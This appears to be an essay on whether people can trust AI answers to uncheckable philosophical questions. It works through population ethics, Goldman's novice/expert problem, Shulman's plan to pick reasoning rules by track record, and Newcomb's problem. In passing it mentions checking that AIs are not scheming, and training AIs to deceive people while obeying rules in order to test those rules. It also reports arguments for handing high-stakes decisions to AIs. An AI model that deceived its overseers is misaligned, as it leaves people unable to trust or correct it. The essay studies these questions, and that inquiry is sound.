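# Checkable grounds for trusting AI on philosophical questions that cannot be checked

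## The problem of trusting an adviser whose answers cannot be checked

Philosophers and AI researchers have begun to discuss whether people should rely on AI systems for answers to philosophical questions, such as what has moral value or which theory of rational choice is right. Most advice eventually meets a test, such as whether the patient recovers or the bridge stands, but philosophical advice usually doesn't. Those who favour relying on AI for such advice therefore propose substitutes that people can test, including a good record on questions with known answers, reasoning that a reader can follow step by step, answers that fit together, agreement between separately trained models, and approval from people who have had time to reflect. A *checkable proxy* is a feature that people can test for and that somebody offers as a sign that an answer is right. Its value as a sign depends on how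 often wrong answers would have it too.

### A question from population ethics

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether adding people whose lives are barely worth living makes the world better. The question belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Total utilitarianism, or totalism, ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, so it implies that adding these people does make the world better, because each life adds a little well-being. Critical-level theories imply that it does not, because they count an extra life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some fixed level. Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that, under totalism, for any population of ten billion very happy people, some much larger population would be better even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

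Researchers can measure related facts, such as how content people are or how many find Parfit's conclusion repugnant. But two people could agree on every such measurement and still disagree about which world is better.

Proof gets further. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded a smaller version of Parfit's argument, the mere addition paradox, in Isabelle/HOL, software that searches for proofs and checks them. The paradox compares three populations (the numbers here are only an illustration). A has a billion people at well-being 100. A+ has the same billion at 100 and a second billion at 50. B has two billion people, all at 80. Three claims about them look plausible:

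- A is better than B, since anyone who denies this will, by repeating the argument, end up denying that A is better than a vast population of lives barely worth living.
- A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living does not make a population worse.
- B is better than A+, since it has the same number of people, a higher average (80 against 75) and no inequality.

Suppose "better than" is transitive, so that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. The last two claims then make B better than A, which contradicts the first claim. The software confirmed this contradiction. When Parent and Benzmüller dropped transitivity, it found a small model in which all three claims are true. They also point to a milder repair, which forbids only loops such as X being strictly better than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X.

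So the proof shows that we must reject at least one of the three claims, or else give up or weaken transitivity, but it doesn't show which of these to do. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, others deny that adding worthwhile lives is always harmless, and Larry Temkin has argued for giving up transitivity. Parent and Benzmüller leave philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive. In economics, *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) gives a way to avoid both the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion, which is that adding miserable lives can be better than adding a larger number of good ones. It still concludes that no theory can satisfy every desirable axiom, so theorists have to choose which axioms to reject and which to weaken.

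A better theory would not settle the matter either. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that variety has value in itself, so that near-copies of an experience add less and less to the value of a world. The view avoids the repugnant conclusion only by assuming that barely good experiences, however many there are, can cover only a small part of the range of experience worth having. MacAskill defends this assumption in two ways. He appeals to an independent notion of similarity, suggesting that a flash of creative insight, for example, does not come in a barely pleasant form. He also appeals to reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements until they fit. But one of those judgements is that the repugnant conclusion is repugnant, so this second defence gives a totalist who does not share that judgement no reason to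 accept the assumption. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* likewise observes that the theory's map of possible experiences rests on intuitions, not on independent facts about the world.

MacAskill told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in February 2026 that ChatGPT Pro had helped him enormously with this theory, letting him formalize mathematical parts that lay beyond his training. Somebody can check that mathematics, but the proposals at issue would also have AI choose the premises.

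### Who wants to rely on AI for philosophy

Much of the recent case for handing decisions to AIs has come out of Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might get safely through the arrival of superintelligent AI. The fullest statement is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), by Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar there who writes under that pen name. The paper argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and much faster than people. It also argues that they should be willing to change their values in response to moral argument, since a civilization that locked in today's values would probably lock in its mistakes too.

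Bentham's Bulldog uses population ethics as his main example of what is at stake. A critical-level theorist's ideal world might contain about 1% of the value it could have had by totalist standards. A totalist's ideal world might be actively bad by critical-level standards, if it is full of people whose welfare is below the critical level. Anyone who expects humanity to settle other star systems, and to fill them according to one of these theories, will think the choice between them is very important. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people will choose correctly by themselves, or listen if an AI tells them the right answer.

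Before the handoff, Bentham's Bulldog would want evidence that the AIs are not scheming, that their preferences stay stable unless there is good reason to change them, that they succeed at lower-stakes work such as running a company, and that they are good at philosophy, which professional philosophers could judge and benchmarks could measure. He grants that ethics does not seem verifiable in the way many other subjects are. In the sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, he calls this the biggest part of the challenge and gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One plan he reviews, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to pick out the AI whose rules of reasoning do best on verifiable questions and then trust it on the others.

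When Adelstein was a guest on Forethought's podcast, he and the host, Fin Moorhouse, discussed whether anyone could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy. Moorhouse doubted that having AIs grade each other's philosophy would work as well as it needs to. In another episode, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written on AI safety, discussed with Forethought whether people must solve metaphilosophy (roughly, explain what philosophical reasoning is and how it gets at the truth) before they can trust AIs on philosophical questions. The problem of trusting AIs may arise even if nobody plans to hand decisions to them. MacAskill told Wiblin that he expects people to leave more and more of their own decisions to AI advisers over the coming years, simply because they will come to trust them.

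### Hard to check, provable, uncheckable

The population question differs from questions that merely take a long time to answer. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can choose between rival authorities, uses the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. A layperson in 2001 could only guess whether that was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, nobody can score a long-range forecast now, but the outcome will eventually provide the *ground truth*, the known correct answer against which to score a response. In the meantime, forecasters can build up a record on shorter-range questions.

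A *formalizable question* is one that people can state precisely enough for a proof or calculation to settle, such as whether the three claims about A, A+ and B are consistent with transitivity. Such a question may be very hard, and a person may need a machine to answer it, but others can check a proof without trusting whoever found it.

Whether adding people with lives barely worth living makes the world better is an *uncheckable question*, because no observation, calculation or accepted procedure can settle whether an answer is right, now or later. It is also an *open question*, because competent philosophers disagree about it and no agreed method decides between them. A question can be uncheckable without being open. Bentham's Bulldog lists things that nobody can directly verify and hardly anyone doubts, such as that stars continue to exist after they have receded beyond the visible universe,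 or that the universe did not spring into being five minutes ago with every appearance of age. If these examples are sound, people can know the answer to a question they cannot check. But when advisers disagree about such a question, people have no easy way to tell which adviser knows the answer.

Some philosophers would object that moral questions can be checked, because moral truth consists in what people would value under ideal conditions of reflection. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this would make things easier for an AI, since it could investigate what people would care about in an imagined situation. But he points out that whether moral truth consists in this is another philosophical question that cannot be verified.

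### How a layperson can choose between experts

People had to rely on advisers they could not check long before AI. Goldman asks what a novice should do when two supposed experts contradict each other and the novice has no opinion in the field that he trusts enough to judge between them. Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, many more than most people do, and has the skill to reach true answers to new questions about it.

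He separates a field's primary questions from its secondary ones, which concern what evidence and arguments exist and what prominent researchers think of them. Someone who knows all the secondary answers is an expert in a weak sense, even if his view of the primary question is wrong. A philosopher can check whether an AI model can describe Parfit's argument correctly and give the main replies. A model that does this well is an expert in the weak sense, but it might still be wrong about whether the extra lives make the world better.

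Goldman names five sources of evidence a novice might use, and says the list may be incomplete. Each source has a counterpart for an AI adviser.

| Goldman's source | What a novice would look at | Counterpart for an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | The case each expert makes and how it stands up to the rival's | Reasoning that people can follow; answers that are consistent with each other |
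| Agreement | How many other experts take the same side | The same answer from separately trained models |
| Appraisal | Ratings by other experts, degrees, credentials | Grades from philosophers or from other AIs |
| Interests and biases | Who has a reason to shade the truth | What the training rewarded, such as siding with the user |
| Track record | Past answers that have since proved right | Scores on questions with known answers |

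An argument can help a novice directly or indirectly. It helps directly when he sees that the premises are true and that they support the conclusion. It helps indirectly when he notices that one expert answers every objection while her rival leaves most unanswered, and infers that she knows more. Goldman is wary of the indirect way because a practised debater can be quick and smooth without being right. The warning should be even stronger for language models, since they are fluent on nearly every subject. A reader can directly assess parts of the population question by following the three claims to their contradiction, but he cannot settle which claim to give up in this way.

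Evidence of bias mostly gives reasons for distrust. Goldman cites a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thinks outsiders find a bias harder to detect when a whole field shares it, because the experts they would consult have it too. Models that different companies trained on much the same human writing could share a bias that is harder to detect for the same reason.

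He thinks track records may be the novice's best source. A novice who can't judge answers in the field can still use track records, he argues, because a statement can be out of a layperson's reach at one time and within it at another, as with the eclipse. Someone who keeps making such statements and keeps turning out to be right must have some special way of knowing. The inference is strongest where a lucky guess is unlikely. Nearly all of the indefinitely many ways to try to land a spacecraft on the moon would have failed, whereas tossing a coin would get about half of all yes-or-no questions right.

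Laypeople can never check the answer to an uncheckable question, so the best source on the list, a track record, is unavailable for the questions the AI proposals address. An AI can still have a track record on other questions. *Warrant* is good reason to believe something, and the proposals depend on a *transfer of warrant*, in which reason to believe the answers that people checked becomes reason to believe the ones they did not. Goldman allows one sort of transfer, in which novices reasonably extend trust from experts who have proved themselves to the people those experts trained or vouch for. That transfer stays within one field. Someone who trusts an AI on population ethics because of its record in mathematics and forecasting needs a reason to think that the skill carries over from one field to another.

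Goldman's list does not include later endorsement, meaning human approval of advice after time, experience or reflection. Waiting for such approval is a little like waiting for a predicted eclipse, except that a person who approves of an AI's moral advice ten years later has not observed that it was right, and may approve because of what the AI has told him in the meantime.

Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about whether trying to work out which expert is reliable will give novices better justified judgements. If that pessimism is right about human experts, whose failures people have had centuries to study, it is almost certainly right about AI philosophers too.

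### How much a passed check is worth

Goldman uses elementary probability to work out how much agreement counts as evidence. The novice should compare how likely the agreement would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the novice already knows the guru's opinion, learning that a follower shares it adds no evidence, because the follower would share it whether it was true or false. The same holds for a follower who copies the guru only some of the time, as long as he is just as likely to do so when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector.

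The comparison works for any checkable proxy. A proxy supports an answer only if right answers pass the check more often than wrong ones do. Take an answer that has even odds of being right before anyone checks it, and suppose that 95% of right answers pass the check and 60% of wrong ones do. The probability that an answer which has passed is right is then

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) ≈ 0.61.

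The check sounds demanding, yet passing it moves confidence only from 50% to 61%. Nearly everything depends on the wrong answers:

| Share of right answers that pass | Share of wrong answers that pass | Confidence after a pass, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 95% | 30% | 76% |
| 95% | 60% | 61% |
| 95% | 80% | 54% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |

In the 60% case, a failure is more informative than a pass. Only 5% of right answers fail, against 40% of wrong ones, so a failure lowers confidence to about 11%. Checks like this are therefore better for ruling answers out than for confirming them. Confidence after a pass also depends on the starting odds. With five rival theories, each 20% likely to be right, a pass would raise confidence in one of them only to about 28%. Passing a second check with the same pass rates would raise the original 61% to about 71% if that check detected errors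 independently of the first, but would leave it at 61% if the check were, in Goldman's terms, a non-discriminating reflector.

For arithmetic, anyone can find these rates by sorting a few thousand answers into right and wrong with an answer key and counting how many in each group pass. No one can sort answers to the population question this way, so the rates have to come from an argument about why wrong answers would fail.

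Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AIs and looking for convergence, because AIs that were getting at the truth should converge. This supplies only half of the argument above, since it leaves open how often AIs would converge on a wrong answer, which they might do because they learned from the same books. He sees a similar problem with grading AIs on philosophical skill, since the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. Both would then pass, and at least one would be wrong.

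An account of how the adviser reached its answer would fill the gap. Goldman says that a second expert's agreement counts if she reached her belief in a way that would have kept her from sharing a mistake by the first. For an AI, the equivalent is something in its training or reasoning that would have stopped it from giving this answer if the answer were false. This is fairly easy to identify in mathematics, because training can penalize wrong answers. For philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog offers an analogy with evolution, which selected people for reproduction and, as a by-product, produced a general ability to reason that also works on philosophical problems. Training for other kinds of success might do the same for AIs. This is the right kind of argument, but it assumes that people do get difficult philosophical questions right, and a sceptic about philosophical knowledge will ask how that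 was checked.

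## Choosing an AI's reasoning rules by their record on answerable questions

In a 2024 interview with Carl Shulman on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the interviewer, Wiblin, pointed out that developers can train a model to forecast by telling it which of its forecasts came true, but they have no similar feedback to give it about what time is or what is good. To justify trusting an AI on such questions, Shulman suggested finding out which ways of reasoning work best on questions with known answers, and then having the AI reason in those ways about everything else.

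### Shulman's proposal

The plan starts with candidate *reasoning rules*, which are explicit principles of inference and evidence that developers train an AI to follow. Shulman models this on constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic. Developers write principles in ordinary language, such as a rule against lying, and an AI judges which of two responses better fits a principle, as a human rater would. His examples of rules include modus ponens (from "if P then Q" and "P", infer "Q"), asking whether one would judge a political case the same way if the parties swapped places, committing to a hypothesis before looking at the data, and running every reasonable analysis of a data set instead of picking one.

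Rules like these can make a large difference. Shulman says that perhaps half of the studies in prestigious journals hold up when other researchers repeat them. Some journals now offer Registered Reports, in which they agree to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. These studies hold up about as often as their statistics imply they should. Equally able scientists get more reliable results because they can no longer choose their hypothesis to fit the data.

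Developers would score each set of rules by how well AIs that follow it answer questions with known answers. Shulman wants the winning set to be as small and simple as possible, because a petabyte of rules could simply list the answers. A page of 3,000 characters takes up about 24,000 bits, enough to store the answers to 24,000 yes-or-no questions. So if adopting a page of rules gets an AI 100,000 more of these questions right out of a million, stored answers can account for at most a quarter of the gain. Shulman would also train AIs to deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules are strict enough to stop them.

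Finally, people would put open questions to an AI that follows the winning rules. Shulman expects its answers to be better than the ones people reach now, and probably much better. When Wiblin asked which controversy it might settle, Shulman declined to name a current one because any example would offend somebody, and gave historical examples instead. Defenders of the divine right of kings made claims about what God had decreed. People who wanted to keep women out of a profession argued that women did not want to enter it, but Shulman points out that if this were true, there would have been no need to bar them.

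An AI with a good record on facts and logic should be good at exposing mistakes like these. Many moral disputes probably contain some, and the plan looks strong for those disputes. But totalists and critical-level theorists would disagree even if nobody made any such mistake.

### Forecasting from 1900

Shulman suggests testing the rules on questions that were once very hard and now have answers. Developers could give an AI only what people knew in 1900 and see whether it could forecast quantum mechanics or modern AI. This test is closer to philosophy than most, because the evidence in 1900 did not settle these questions, so the AI would have to use judgement.

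Later in the interview he warns that such test questions are few and correlated. People can generate millions of games of Go, but they have only one history to draw questions from. If developers train an AI on the right answer about quantum mechanics, they also give it a hint about nuclear weapons, so its later success on nuclear weapons is weaker evidence. He contrasts this with predicting the romantic lives of 100 million people, which are largely independent.

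Correlation also limits how well developers can rank the rules. Suppose they collect 1,000 forecasting questions about the twentieth century, and the results on any two of them have a correlation of 0.1. By the standard formula, these are worth only

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) ≈ 10

independent questions. With ten questions, a rule set that is right 70% of the time would lose to one that is right 60% of the time in about a quarter of contests.

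### A version with more philosophical rules

Bentham's Bulldog calls the rule sets "epistemic constitutions" and proposes that they differ in more philosophical ways. The AIs might differ in how much weight they put on intuitions, whether they favor simplicity or a close fit to the data, and whether they trust intuitions about general principles or about particular cases. Developers would compare them in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. He considers this arguably the most promising plan available, ahead of having successive generations of AIs grade each other's philosophy.

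This version relies on the record for more than Shulman's examples do. Committing to a hypothesis in advance can help anyone who analyses data, so a test full of data analysis can show whether that rule is a good one. But the weight given to a moral intuition about a particular case hardly ever matters in physics, so a physics test can show little about which weight is best.

### The record in late 2026

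AI's record on answerable questions is now very strong. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from the standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of code, and no paper explains it. The software Lean checked the proof, and on 21 November two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it.

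In physics, *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research-level problems with answers that people could verify. The agents could search the literature and write scripts. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right, for less than $3 per problem on average.

The physics result may be more informative for Shulman's purposes. A proof checker rejects every faulty proof, so a mathematician who uses one can end up with a correct proof even if the AI wrote many bad ones first. The physics agents had to reach a final answer without such a checker, as an AI must when it answers a philosophical question. But *TheoPhysEval* also discusses why agents that calculate so well have not yet led the way to breakthroughs in theoretical physics. So even within one field, success on well-posed problems has not so far brought success at everything else the field requires.

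Developers also can't rank the candidate rule sets by score if all of them get 48 or 49 questions right out of 50. They would need harder questions, but as models improve, more and more of the remaining hard questions will be ones that nobody can mark.

GPT-6 Astra does less well on a much easier test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people typically solve in about a minute, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in the front of a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. GPT-6 Astra was right 96.8% of the time on a single try, but its score fell to 83.4% when it had to get all four variants right on four tries each. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

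These figures make models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions, since Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which philosophers seldom have to do. Some of the other findings are more worrying for anyone who hopes to transfer warrant from one subject to another:

- Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while all 18 almost always got the other three right.
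- Models tended to do worst on the types of task that people found easiest, and best on those that people found hardest. People therefore can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to guess where a model will go wrong.
- In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle without taking in a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Philosophers often argue by changing one detail of a familiar case, so this kind of error could matter more in philosophy than it does here.

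### Identical records, different answers

Even a perfect record would not answer the main objection. Two rule sets could be identical except in how they treat moral intuitions about particular cases. Full Weight takes these intuitions at face value, while Discount cuts their plausibility by a quarter on the grounds that general principles are more trustworthy. Under both, the AI gives up the least plausible claim whenever several claims can't all be true.

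Now give both AIs the mere addition paradox, with its populations A, A+ and B. Suppose they rate the claims for plausibility out of ten, as follows (the ratings are invented):

| Claim | What supports it | Full Weight | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better than B | The intuition that Parfit's conclusion is repugnant | 8 | 6 |
| A+ is at least as good as A | The principle that adding lives worth living does no harm | 7 | 7 |
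| B is better than A+ | The principle that a higher and more equal average is better | 9 | 9 |
| "Better than" is transitive | A principle about comparisons in general | 9 | 9 |

Full Weight gives up the claim that A+ is at least as good as A, and so avoids the repugnant conclusion. Discount gives up the claim that A is better than B, and repeating the argument then leads to the repugnant conclusion. They conflict on whether A is better than B, so at least one of them is wrong.

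Suppose developers also test both on a million questions in mathematics, physics and forecasting. None of these questions depends on a moral intuition about a particular case, so the discount never changes an answer. If Full Weight gets 970,000 right, Discount gets the same ones right. This record is equally likely whichever of them treats moral intuitions correctly. Someone who began with even odds between them should therefore still have even odds, and another billion questions of the same kind would not change that.

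Keeping the rules short stops a rule set from hiding thousands of answers, but a short rule can still decide much of a philosophical question. The rule "give no weight to moral intuitions about particular cases" is nine words long, and it settles much of population ethics.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that something like this could happen. He says that good reasoning in verifiable fields might mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while getting ethics right might depend on starting with the right intuitions. He hopes the training that produces a superintelligence would also give it accurate intuitions, free of the usual human biases. He also suggests combining the views of the AIs that have the best constitutions, so that the peculiarities of any one of them matter less. But Full Weight and Discount tied, so both would be included, and the record doesn't show how much weight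 each should get.

He adds that if this plan can't give people assurance about AI philosophy, it's hard to see what could. He may be right, but that is only a reason to prefer the plan to its rivals, and the best available plan could still produce answers that deserve little trust.

### Calibrating a moral adviser

Philosophers discussed a similar problem about human advisers before anyone applied it to AI. Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) addresses moral realists, who think moral questions have answers that don't depend on what anybody believes. If they are right, some people are presumably better than others at finding those answers, and taking the word of those people should be as normal as taking a doctor's. Yet it seems odd to become convinced that eating meat is wrong purely because an expert said so.

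McGrath argues that people can't measure how reliable a moral expert is without independent access to the moral facts. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, because they can see rain without relying on the forecaster or being good at forecasting. People can check a moral adviser only against their own moral judgement, which is what they wanted the adviser to improve. They learn little if the adviser agrees with them, and they can't tell who is mistaken if it disagrees. An AI that was better at ethics than the people testing it would therefore lose marks on the questions where its help was most useful.

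*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers another explanation of why deferring on moral questions seems odd. It compares this with deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed than oneself to know the answer. On this account, the oddness should fade once people have good reason to think an adviser is better placed than they are. Shulman's plan is meant to provide that reason for AI advisers, but if McGrath is right, it does so only for subjects in which people can check the answers.

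### Ways to break the tie

Besides stopping cheating, Shulman's preference for small rule sets might help choose between rule sets that score equally well. If Discount applied to every kind of intuition, it might well improve scores on answerable questions, because people's intuitions about physics and probability are often wrong. A rule set that exempted moral intuitions would score just as well, but it would need an extra clause, and scientists are usually right to distrust a theory with an exception that isn't needed to explain the data.

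This reply has some force, but it depends on the exception being arbitrary. People's expectations don't change how a dropped ball falls. However, if moral truth consists in what people would value after ideal reflection, as some philosophers think, their reactions to cases may be part of what makes a moral answer right. That would be a good reason to treat those reactions differently. Simplicity would also favour totalism directly, since a critical-level theory is totalism plus one extra number, the level. But people trust simple theories in science because they have often predicted better than complicated ones, and simple theories of value have no comparable record.

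Developers could also choose the rules using some fields and score them on a field they left out. They might pick the winner using mathematics, physics and economics, test it on history, and then repeat this with each of the other fields left out. If the winning rules also did best on the fields left out, that would be good evidence that some ways of reasoning work well across very different subjects. The test would also expose rules that suited only one subject. But developers can mark only answerable fields, so they could never use philosophy as the field left out, and Full Weight and Discount would tie every time.

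Questions that used to be philosophical would make a better test. In 1900 serious thinkers disputed whether atoms were real or just a useful fiction, and experiments settled this within about a decade. An AI that got several such questions right, using only the evidence of the time, would have shown something close to philosophical judgement. But somebody eventually found a method for answering these questions, and the ones philosophers still argue about may have resisted every method because they are of a different kind.

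Adding philosophical questions whose answers people are sure of would also help somewhat. For example, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that philosophers know average utilitarianism is false. That theory ranks outcomes by average well-being, so it implies that if everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony makes the world better. A rule set that led an AI to accept this would score lower, as almost everyone would think it should.

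This method runs into trouble when people disagree about what they are sure of. Bentham's Bulldog also says he knows the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. In that problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erase her memory in between, and ask her on waking how likely it is that the coin landed heads. He says one third, while other philosophers say one half. Full Weight and Discount could easily agree on every case that nearly everybody accepts. To separate them, the answer key would have to include the repugnant conclusion itself, and whoever chose the correct answer for that item would have decided the question before the AI saw it.

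People could instead judge the rules on their own plausibility, as philosophers judge any other principle. Bentham's Bulldog observes that people neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it. Someone might argue that nobody can imagine a population large enough to make Parfit's conclusion true, so people should discount their sense that it is repugnant. This argument would support Discount, and it rests partly on psychology that researchers can test. A critic would reply that people are repelled by how poor each life is, and that picturing more such lives more vividly would make no difference.

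People who choose between Full Weight and Discount in this way rely on their own judgement about moral intuitions, and the AI's physics scores don't support that part of the case. Still, it would be a mistake to dismiss the approach just because it involves some philosophy, since people have to choose between rules somehow.

### Whether philosophy's methods differ from those of science

How far the record supports an AI's other philosophical answers depends partly on whether philosophers and scientists reason in the same way. Wei Dai thinks they probably don't. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an online essay, quotes him as writing in 2023 that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that their methods look different, at least on the surface. Dai would find it suspicious if the same AI methods worked equally well for both. He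 also discussed, in an interview with Forethought, whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their coding, mathematics and science.

A comment on the essay points out that philosophy lacks the accounts of good reasoning that mathematics and science have. Mathematicians have logic and set theory, which describe what counts as a proof. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No real computer could carry it out in full, but it gives a rough account of what good scientific reasoning approximates and why simplicity helps. If a preference for simple theories succeeds on scientific questions, people can explain why, but they have no such explanation for why it should succeed in ethics.

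Timothy Williamson, until recently Oxford's Wykeham Professor of Logic, takes the opposite view in *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture in the Royal Institute of Philosophy's 2025–26 series. He calls the belief that philosophy is unlike everything else "a somewhat narcissistic delusion" and argues that philosophy is a science in the broad sense of a systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. Like mathematics and history, it is not a natural science. Philosophers use logical proof, common knowledge, thought experiments and the findings of other fields, and he holds that a person's evidence is everything that person knows. He thinks philosophers could make faster progress if they built simplified models more often, as astronomers do when they treat planets as points.

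*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that if philosophers use much the same methods as scientists and advance by many small contributions, an AI that can automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The essay's author nonetheless thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but is not confident of this.

Williamson has a good answer to the point about formal theories, which is that historians have no formal theory of their method either and still find out what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg. On his view, anyone who knows that a moral claim is true may use it as evidence, which also supports testing AIs on philosophical cases that people are sure of. But he dismisses doing philosophy by opinion poll, because a poll shows only what people think. An answer key would therefore have to contain what people know, and totalists and their critics disagree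 about whether anyone knows that Parfit's conclusion is false.

But Williamson's view supports only limited transfer of skill to philosophy. He holds that philosophy differs from other sciences about as much as they differ from each other, and they differ a great deal. Skill at proving theorems, for example, is little reason to trust a mathematician about the Battle of Gettysburg. If Williamson is right, developers can estimate how well skill carries over to philosophy by measuring how well it carries over from mathematics to history, so testing on a left-out field is very useful. If Dai is right, philosophy is a different kind of field, and good results on history would be little evidence of skill at it. Researchers have begun to look for more direct evidence by measuring whether skill at settled questions in decision theory correlates with particular views on disputed ones.

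A simple model shows how much this dispute matters. Suppose that if skill carries over from answerable questions to philosophy, an AI is equally accurate on both, and that if it doesn't, the AI does no better on philosophy than picking one of five rival theories at random.

| Probability that skill carries over | Confidence in the answer, with a 90% record | Confidence in the answer, with a 98% record |
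|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 59% |
| 80% | 76% | 82% |

If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI's skill on answerable questions carries over to philosophical ones, improving its record from 90% to 98% raises their confidence in its philosophical answer by only four percentage points. Becoming 80% sure that the skill carries over would raise their confidence by 21 points, even if the record stayed at 90%.

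## Newcomb's problem: skill at settled questions and views on disputed ones

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is a good place to look for a link between skill and opinion. Many of its questions, such as what a given theory recommends in a given case, have agreed answers. But philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Researchers can ask the same AI models both kinds of question and see whether the models that do best on the settled ones favour one side of the dispute.

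### Two boxes and a predictor

A woman faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Yesterday a very reliable predictor forecast her choice. If it forecast that she would one-box, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and otherwise it left that box empty.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of people. On EDT's reckoning, the two choices are worth:

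- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, and with these prizes it would do so for any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that would cause the best outcome. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing the woman does now can change that. If she thinks there is a probability *p* that the money is there, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is.

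Running the game wouldn't settle the argument, because both sides already agree on what would happen. If a hundred people of each kind played, the one-boxers would leave with about $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with about $11,000. A one-boxer thinks that a theory of rational choice has failed if its followers predictably end up poorer. A two-boxer replies that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that every one-boxer turned down a guaranteed $1,000. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by how well the people who make it do on average, or by how much better a particular person would have done by choosing differently.

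*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) observes that many theorists hold strong opinions about which theory is best for Newcomb's problem without specifying an objective measure for ranking the theories. The paper proposes using expected utility under an explicit causal model of the problem. A calculation can then rank the theories, but only for people who accept that measure and model.

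### Separating what models know from what they prefer

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Its capability questions have answers that both sides accept, such as what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. Its attitude questions mostly ask what an agent should do when CDT and EDT recommend different things. Models that did better on the capability questions gave answers more favourable to EDT on the attitude questions, according to the summary of the paper's finding in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

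Anthropic put the same questions to its own recent models and found the same pattern. When it let each model use more computation before answering, the models understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often. This is more informative than a comparison between models, which may differ in size, age and training text. Here the model stays the same, so the change in its answers must come from the extra reasoning or from something it recalls while reasoning.

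A one-boxer might argue that if AIs favour one-boxing more as they come to understand decision theory better, perhaps one-boxing is right. This argument treats the models' skill on the capability questions, which people can mark, as a reason to trust their answers to the attitude questions, which people can't. It requires that, if one-boxing were wrong, greater skill would not have pushed the models towards it.

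### Philosophers who specialize in decision theory

Human specialists lean the other way. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers about Newcomb's problem in their 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys. Two online essays, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, compare how different groups answered.

| Group | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who took a side |
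|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 (217 people) | 18% | 16% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty, 2009 (931) | 21% | 31% | 40% |
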